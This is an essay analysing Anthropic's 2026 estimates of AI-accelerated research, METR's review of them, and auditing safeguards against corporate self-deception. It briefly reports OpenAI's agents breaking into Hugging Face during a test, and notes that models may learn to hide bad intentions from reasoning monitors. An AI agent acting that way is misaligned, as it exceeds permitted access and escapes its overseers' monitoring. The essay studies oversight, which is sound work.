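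But its timing and terms also suit Anthropic. Jacob Coxon had resigned that week, and Joe Benton, who worked on safety at the company, announced his resignation the day before the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and hadn't delayed its plans to go public. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing work on safety, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (Choe, 2026). Amodei says coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage, a promise that is especially attractive to the company in the lead.

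Karpf describes a combination of sincerity and self-interest that we would expect from self-deception, but an honest leader with the same evidence might make the same proposals. The first step, inviting evaluators in, doesn't separate the two explanations well either. It is evidence against selective disclosure, because evaluators might reveal what the company has hidden. But a self-deceived company would be less afraid to invite them, since it would expect them to confirm that it is safe. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent without legal backing, especially if they hope to get jobs at the company.

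Amodei's November essay weakens Karpf's claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic. He wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from liability. Both would raise Anthropic's costs. But publishing an essay commits the company to little, so an outsider should compare it with the wording Anthropic proposes to legislators.

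Overall, the September call suggests honest learning about how dangerous AI has become, but it is little help in judging whether Anthropic assesses its own role fairly. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and still thinks his company's record supports its strategy.

The call also tested Karnofsky's claim that rivals don't want to slow down. Altman quickly promised to adopt the first step, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed too. If they meant it, AI had become more of a coordination problem than Karnofsky thought in 2025, perhaps because of what happened that summer. But they may only have been polite, in which case they will find reasons to reject any agreement that would slow them down.

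### Signs of motivated use

An honest developer should be able to say what would make it stop. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". That condition depends on the company's own belief, which self-deception would distort. A better condition would be one outsiders can check, such as a reviewer's estimate that the company has sped up the arrival of dangerous AI by more than a year. Refusing to name such a condition even to a confidential reviewer would be a sign of bias.

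Outsiders should also ask how the company knows its rivals are careless. The company should judge rivals by the same evidence it would accept about itself, including incidents, safeguards and promises kept. Amodei acknowledges that incidents like the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the rival is a country, the company needs to explain what that country would do with a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". If the company has intelligence about a rival that it can't publish, it could show that evidence to a reviewer.

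A company that races only because others do should be working hard to change that. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that anyone who truly feared both a Chinese victory and a race would at least raise the idea of a treaty. This criticism has had less force against Anthropic since September, when Amodei called for international coordination. In November, he praised the White House for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Earlier in the year, Williams and Freund had argued that, by its own logic, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

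Antitrust law may limit what companies can agree among themselves, and Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. A developer could show it is serious by telling regulators exactly how much it would slow down if named rivals did the same. If the rivals accepted and the developer then found a new reason to continue, its original reason was probably not the real one.

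Finally, the argument is less convincing when every rival makes it. If three developers each say that the other two are the careless ones, at least two of them are wrong, although all three could be safer than some reckless newcomer. Their estimates can also be inconsistent with one another. If each of the three puts its own chance of leading at 40%, the total is 120%. A regulator could privately collect these estimates, along with each developer's estimate of the risk if each rival led, and check whether every company rated itself most favorably.

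## A full diagnosis: Anthropic's 2026 estimates of AI-accelerated research

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In November, it said it had met its threshold for a doubling. METR read a private version of the August estimate and spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, so outsiders know an unusual amount about how Anthropic reached its answers. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. The dispute is about how fast research was moving and whether Anthropic described that speed fairly.

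### The threshold and its revision

Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause.

Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold in mid-2026, but the factor of two predates that revision. In February, the company's argument for low risk still depended on whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. By April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described the threshold as "dramatic acceleration" by a factor of two. The July version also counts models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at an acceptable cost.

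A company that rewrites a threshold shortly before reporting on it deserves some suspicion. But Anthropic announced in November that it had met the revised version, so any attempt to stay below the threshold by rewording it worked for about four months at most.

The rule about expectations matters because speed is measured late. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the kind of index Anthropic uses, points out that a model's score reflects the work that went into it. If a model makes researchers much faster in July, the effect shows up in the scores of later models, perhaps months afterwards. In a November filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had occurred, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026).

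| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| By early July | Anthropic's system card for Mythos | Overall speedup "well short of" 2 |
| August 14 | Public risk report | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| November 2 | Amended share-sale filing | Anthropic may "imminently" meet the threshold, though no current model has |
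| November 5 | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met it, based on expected progress |

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two entries can both be true, even though they look contradictory. The system card is about one model, while the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

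### Two versions of the August estimate

Anthropic's public risk report said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report rated the risk from automated research "low". In the view of rud.is, it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because the best tests had become saturated.

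In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

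If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true speedup exceeds 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but Anthropic still publicly described a close call as a plain "not yet".

Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain the difference well, because a rival would learn very little about Anthropic's methods from the admission that the speedup might be above 2. A more innocent explanation is that someone shortened a complicated passage for the public version and kept only the central estimate.

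Anthropic also made the difference easy to discover. It gave the private version to METR, which began its work on August 12, two days before the public report came out. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording from METR's review, but the wording became public. A company trying to mislead people for long would hardly have let that happen.

Still, the public waited 83 days for the franker version. If research was moving at twice its earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about five and a half months.

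The August sentence also leaves out what Anthropic expected. A company whose central estimate is just below 2, and whose models are still improving, might well expect to reach 2 soon. If Anthropic expected this in August, it may already have met the threshold, even if the true speedup was only 1.8. That depends on how soon the doubling has to come and how confident the company has to be, and careful readers of the policy could disagree about both.

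### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let them include models that Anthropic never released. They didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

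METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse requests for data. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had no finding on this yet for Anthropic to suppress, but Anthropic may have known what METR would find.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing the redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

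Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, an acceleration of 1.9 means it now rises by 19.

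The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data therefore can't rule out a very small acceleration.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure based only on Anthropic's models may be the better estimate.

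The earlier period could also have been unusually slow. In the example above, if Anthropic's typical pace was really 12 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration would be about 1.6.

The evidence for a lasting acceleration is more convincing when it includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The newer internal models don't fit that account, but outsiders who hadn't seen their scores had a reasonable case against acceleration.

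METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. AP's claim is broader than METR's finding, which doesn't cover open-ended work such as choosing what to research.

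### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. At that share, the pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate (1 + 1 ÷ 0.8) to meet a threshold that required AI alone to double it. Anthropic's threshold is easier to meet because it counts the whole doubling as long as AI plausibly explains a substantial part of it.

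When Anthropic's capability index first bent upward, the company attributed the change to advances by human researchers, not to AI. This explanation might look like an excuse on its own, but METR's finding about late 2025 makes it more believable, though it doesn't prove it.

Staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas. An experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for computing power, though, and its result may be useless.

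A July note published by METR (2026) helps compare the two kinds of speedup. Its author guessed that overall progress would double when AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, because research also depends on compute. One simple formula that fits this guess is

overall speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55

A researcher speedup of 12 would then give an overall speedup of about 4, which is above even the high figure that would not have surprised METR. The formula is only an illustration and may not hold at such high values. But the polls probably overstate what AI contributes to research, just as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial overstated how much AI helped them. In a forum thread started by wunan, skeptics cited that trial as a reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier staff estimates too.

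This gave Anthropic a fair reason to think in August that its estimate of just below 2 was more likely too high than too low. Reducing the estimate was sensible if it relied heavily on staff impressions, but the company would need another reason if it relied on measured progress.

### What outsiders expected

Several outsiders also expected less acceleration than METR found.

| Date | Forecaster | Estimate | What it describes |
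|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Redwood Research | About 1.55 | How much faster AI made Anthropic's staff |
| July 2026 | METR researcher | 2, possibly within "the next year or so" | Overall research progress |
| Before METR's November report | Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | 1.15 to 1.3 | Speedup during 2026 |

The estimates measure different things, so they can't show who was most accurate. Redwood Research also had low confidence in its figure. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

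Public data were hard to interpret. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

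These forecasts are evidence that Anthropic was honestly uncertain, because people without its incentives underestimated by as much or more. They are weaker evidence about August, because the outsiders didn't have the scores of unreleased models, while Anthropic had an indicator close to 2 in its private report.

Some outsiders did expect rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised, since staff at the labs had been warning that progress was speeding up. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. METR's official review more cautiously called this "plausible" for the July models.

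### Which answer did Anthropic want?

A charge of motivated reasoning requires a conclusion that the organization had reason to welcome, and Anthropic had reasons to welcome either answer. A speedup below 2 kept it under a safety threshold. Crossing that threshold can trigger an external review and raises questions about whether its safeguards are ready.

A high speedup, however, appeals to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. The October 26 version did not warn that the threshold was near, but Anthropic added that warning a week later. *Ghosts in the Machine* repeats TechCrunch's caveat that such a filing is both disclosure and marketing.

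The November announcement is therefore weaker evidence of candor than an admission that could only hurt the company would be. In August, the safety threshold gave Anthropic a reason to prefer a low estimate, but the company also had a reason to prefer a high one, because it was about to ask investors to believe in AI-driven research. Anyone who thinks incentives pushed the estimate down has to explain why the threshold influenced Anthropic more than the need to persuade investors.

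In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was already speeding up development. The August dispute is only about whether the speedup had reached a particular size.

On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If Anthropic had announced the threshold only to impress investors, it would have had little reason to give up sales. But pausing releases doesn't necessarily slow research, since employees can keep using unreleased models to build the next ones.

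### What the redactions hide

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it covered, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that keeping the details private made METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said that Anthropic had a commercial interest in doing so and that competitors could use the details to speed up their own research.

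That reason is serious, because if Anthropic has found ways to double its pace, publishing them could speed up the whole industry, which is one of the dangers the threshold is meant to detect. But redacting them also protects Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Each could change a different part of the diagnosis.

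The estimates of algorithmic progress, together with the intermediate measures, could show whether the benchmark figure of 1.9 reflects real improvements in how Anthropic builds models. If they pointed to 1.3, Anthropic's public statement in August would look accurate and METR's conclusion too high, whereas 3 would mean the company had badly understated the speedup. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. This may be right, though METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

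*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the coming year. Readers can't check this, because a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power or good research ideas would appear mainly in the redacted material. If there is a bottleneck, Anthropic may have declared the threshold met too early.

Anthropic's forecasts matter most for judging its honesty, because the threshold covers expected progress. If the company already expected a doubling within a few months in August, its public statement left out the most important fact. If it expected the speedup to level off at 1.7, it had a good reason not to declare the threshold met, and it learned something new before November. Publishing a single dated forecast would probably reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models, so the worry about helping rivals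 is a weaker reason for hiding it.

### Weighing the explanations

The markers don't all point the same way. The table covers the ones that bear on this case.

| Marker | Evidence | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public views differ | Only the private report called a speedup above 2 plausible | Selective disclosure, fairly strongly |
| Errors run one way | Anthropic's public estimates before November were below METR's, but so were several outsiders' | Honest uncertainty, weakly |
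| Bad news gets stricter scrutiny | Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high | Unclear without its reasons |
| Conclusion survives the loss of its evidence | Anthropic changed its answer in November | Against self-deception |
| No stated condition for changing one's mind | The threshold has a number, but "expected" is vague | Against self-deception, weakly |
| Critics' best argument misstated | McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions | Against self-deception |
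| Threshold revisions mostly lenient | Anthropic revised the threshold, then said it had met it | Little either way |

Selective disclosure best explains the public sentence in August. Anthropic's analysts saw a real chance that the speedup exceeded 2 and wrote this down, so the company was not hiding the possibility from itself. The omission was fairly mild, because Anthropic told readers that AI had made its research significantly faster, and its central estimate was below 2. But "not yet" was more reassuring than what the company believed about the speedup, which determines whether it has met the threshold.

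A similar question applies to later public estimates. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. That is consistent with a private estimate near 2, but a reader who saw only the public figure would probably have assumed a speedup smaller than 2. The system card may have measured the speedup differently, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

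Honest uncertainty explains the estimate itself better than self-deception does. After eleven weeks with the data, METR still could not rule out 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. Anthropic's decision to invite METR in also counts in its favor, but mainly as evidence against deliberate concealment. The closeness of Anthropic's private estimate to METR's is stronger evidence against self-deception, because staff with a strong bias toward a comfortable answer would probably have settled on a figure well below 2.

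Honest error may explain the earlier failures to notice an acceleration, since the index responds slowly. But it is a poor explanation for the August wording, because the private report had already identified the problem.

Anthropic may also have been right in August. METR found it only plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, and a true speedup of 1.7 or 1.8 would fit most of the public evidence. The public statement would then have been correct about the speedup but still have hidden how unsure the company was.

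If Anthropic deceived itself, it was most likely about future progress. Staff could have accurately recorded a speedup just below 2 and still avoided asking when it would pass 2, because the answer would have triggered the threshold. The November 10 decision rests on expected progress, so an investigator should find out which forecast changed after August and when. A new forecast based on models that finished training in the fall would suggest that Anthropic had learned something. If the August forecast had already predicted a doubling and nobody compared it with the threshold, the investigator should ask why.

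The drafts of the public report would also help show why it omits the sentence about exceeding 2. If an editor cut the sentence to save space, and cut reassuring details just as readily, the difference between the two versions may have been an accident. If someone removed it after discussing how the public or investors would react, Anthropic knowingly disclosed selectively.

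## Judging the safeguards against self-deception

Outsiders learned how close Anthropic's August estimate was to the threshold only because METR had read the private version. Board members and regulators can't always count on an outside reviewer having such access, so they need to know in advance whether a developer's safeguards would catch a biased judgment.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | How it fails | What to ask for |
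|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and tests fixed in advance | Moving the line after seeing the result | Staff pick an easy test or leave key terms vague | A dated copy held by an outsider |
| Assessors who don't report to product leaders | Knowing the boss's preferred answer before seeing the evidence | Assessors still own shares, or others can overrule them | Who sets their pay, and who has overruled them |
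| A team paid to argue the opposite case | A one-sided search for evidence | Colleagues treat its objections as a formality | Its original memo, and what changed as a result |
| Recorded probabilities | Vague claims and convenient memories | Staff forecast only easy questions | The full list of forecasts, scored by someone else |
| External review | Blind spots that colleagues share, and selective disclosure | The reviewer depends on the company for access | The contract, and a list of refused requests |

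It also helps to ask when each safeguard last changed a decision the company wanted to make. If a safeguard has never done so in dozens of releases, either the company has made no serious mistakes or the safeguard has little power.

### Safeguards inside the company

Registering a plan in advance lets outsiders see departures from it. Navaie, for example, registered a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers, with two people coding each one, so readers can see that the pilot study, with ten papers and one coder, fell well short. A developer could register its tests, its scoring rules and the results that would trigger safeguards.

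A developer should also register in advance what evidence it will use if a model scores above a test's cutoff. Anthropic had a cutoff for its second research suite, but after Claude Opus 4.6 scored above it, the company relied mainly on a staff survey. If Anthropic had designed the survey before seeing the score, outsiders would have had less reason to suspect that it was looking for a reassuring answer.

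Separate reporting lines for risk assessors help because people seem to slant evidence more when they know which side they are on before reading it. Ideally, an assessor should finish the risk rating before anyone sets a launch date. But a separate reporting line won't help if executives can ignore the rating without giving a reason.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which tests the company's safety arguments, wrote its own review of the company's 2025 sabotage report, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of that review. The draft lets an outsider check whether the company answered its internal critics or only softened their objections. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again saw a draft internal review for the February 2026 report, along with five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more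 than two dozen questions.

A separate team of critics can also make the report's writers less careful, because they may leave the doubting to the critics. The students in the lawsuit experiment became less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case. Those writing a risk report should likewise list its weaknesses before they read the critics' memo.

In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, partly to reveal surprises. Staff could usefully estimate the chance that an outside reviewer will rate the risk higher than the company does. They would learn the answer within months, whereas a forecast about a catastrophe might never be settled. An outsider should choose some of the questions so that staff can't avoid the uncomfortable ones.

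### What an outside reviewer can add

For its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its assessment depended on and asked the company to confirm them. One was that training had put no direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them.

Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that this might be wrong, then revised parts of its report. The mistake could have been honest, but it made the model's reasoning look like better evidence of safety than it was, and Anthropic corrected it only after an outsider asked.

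METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak reassurance. If 20% of employees knew about a problem, there would be an 80% chance that one randomly chosen employee didn't know about it, but only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of ten did.

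### How the terms changed

The terms of METR's reviews have varied a good deal.

| Review | METR's access | Company's control over publication | What METR could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one formal interview | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | Whether Anthropic's redactions to its own report were justified |
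| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Best internal models, with their raw reasoning, and other private information | No right of approval, but any company could withdraw silently | METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant |
| Anthropic misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal report only | Anthropic could veto publication | Anthropic removed nothing |
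| Anthropic research-speed review, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories | What METR thinks of the redactions, without revealing their content |

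In 2025, Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for leaks, not approve the conclusions. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so the review didn't test what would happen in a serious disagreement. METR also judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the stated reasons, the public's interest in knowing, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR (2026) again used four criteria in its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

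The 2026 pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of them could block the final report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement. However, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without the public finding out. Suppose six companies join such a pilot, three have serious problems, and each of those three has a 50% chance of leaving. On average, about a third of the companies in the published report will have serious problems, compared with half of those that joined.

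METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It said that its need for good working relationships had influenced such decisions. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary caution, but a reviewer who needs to be invited back may apply that standard more strictly to criticism than to praise.

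### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had started talks with several other evaluators, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

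Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

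These terms are better than those of the November review, perhaps because that review began in August, before the announcement. The preset categories could still cover much of the evidence about research speed, so readers should check the redaction statement in each new report.

Evaluators need access, but they also need to know what to look for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests.

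Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can partly compensate for METR's lack of authority, because it can demand an external review even when executives don't want one, and can approve the reviewer. But the trustees have to suspect a problem first, and they depend largely on the company for information. A regulator should ask whether the trust has ever used this power, and whether evaluators can contact the trustees without going through management.

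### What the other companies allow

OpenAI has let outsiders test some of its safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI also completed a checklist like Anthropic's when METR evaluated GPT-5. Sam Altman promised in September to give evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so an outsider should ask OpenAI for the signed terms.

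Google and Meta gave METR their best internal models and private information for the 2026 pilot. METR's updates page lists several reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work, but none devoted to Google or Meta. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with five companies, and xAI isn't one of them.

### When a reviewer has ties to the company

Removing a company's veto protects what a reviewer publishes, but the reviewer's private opinion may already be biased. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, for example, advisers favored their client's side even in valuations the client would never see.

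The advisers' type of pay made no significant difference, so turning down a fee, as METR did for its November review, may not make a reviewer impartial. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't need fees from developers. But it needs access to their models and data, and the companies have also given it free use of their models.

Gyges also quotes a METR disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that METR works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

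The problem is probably smaller for METR than the experiment suggests, because the participants had to represent one side and METR doesn't represent Anthropic. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the evidence for the company's February rating and over the early-warning threshold. These disagreements count against Gyges' claim that METR can't be a meaningful check, but they don't show that METR is unbiased, since a less friendly reviewer might have been harsher.

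A developer could test this by giving the same evidence to a second team whose members have no friends at the company and don't hope to work there. Both teams would write down their ratings before talking to each other. If METR's ratings were consistently lower than the second team's, its ties to the company would be one possible reason.

Letting a company choose its reviewer can also bias the risk estimate, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose four equally competent reviewers would give estimates that differ only by random error. The lowest of the four will on average be about one standard deviation below the true risk, so a company that always hires the most reassuring reviewer will tend to underestimate its risk.

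### A proposal for auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes several ways to reduce auditors' dependence on the developers they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and staff would wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction. The paper also calls for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Some of its authors work for METR and other organizations that evaluate AI, so they may benefit if the proposals are adopted.

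Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would see private records, such as how the company divides its computing power, and could interview staff. They would state the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and the finding would expire when those conditions changed. The board would get the complete report even if the public got a redacted one.

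The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more private information and relies less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

An audit that rules out deception can still miss self-deception, because a self-deceived company tells its auditor what it sincerely believes. An auditor who compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report would have caught the difference between them, but would have missed a bias that affected both. The proposal partly addresses this by letting auditors set their own criteria instead of checking only the tests a company has chosen.

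The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want it to come from a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. She thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She would rather evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

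By that standard, the heavily redacted November review was only a partial success. A company that can't publish its evidence could show it to a second evaluator, who would report whether the first evaluator's conclusions followed from it.

### Should admitting danger cost less?

The main evidence for reducing the consequences of admitting that a model is dangerous is Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to find its models safe. Disclosure rules can create similar pressure. METR has acknowledged that greater transparency might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR suggests, among other remedies, letting developers share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

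Others want outsiders to judge the danger and decide how to respond. Cotra thinks reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. She expects outside scientists to weigh safety against speed differently from company employees, because a catastrophe would harm both groups but the scientists gain less from going faster.

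Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some support to both views. By August, it had dropped its general commitment to pause, so admitting danger should have had milder consequences for the company. Its private August report was frank about research speed, which is the sort of honesty Karnofsky hoped for, but the public version was more reassuring. The lower stakes may have helped Anthropic's staff judge the evidence fairly, but they weren't enough to make the company equally frank with the public.

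OpenAI made its August announcement about Astra despite its framework's burdensome requirements for Critical models. This is some evidence that lighter consequences aren't needed, though it is only one case.

Judging a safeguard also means comparing the cost of admitting a danger with the cost of not looking for it. Suppose a developer thinks a test has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that would cost $500 million to address. The test has an expected cost of $100 million. If an outsider has a 50% chance of noticing that the developer skipped the test, the fine for skipping it would have to exceed $200 million to make testing cheaper. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make little difference.

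An evaluator inside the company who was certain to notice would reduce the necessary fine to $100 million. Lowering the cost of a bad result from $500 million to $50 million would reduce the fine further, to $10 million. But if the developer saves that money by leaving out safeguards, the public bears more of the risk. It would be safer to protect a company from penalties for reporting a danger while letting a regulator decide what safeguards the model needs. The same costs can give people who deceive themselves a motive to avoid the test, even though they don't make this calculation.

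A law could place evaluators inside companies or require official approval before a model's release. Evaluators with legal authority wouldn't need an invitation, which would answer Gyges' main objection. Requiring approval would make the developer prove its case to someone with less to gain from the release, but it could miss models that only employees use. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A requirement for approval before release wouldn't, on its own, have prompted a regulator to examine that test.
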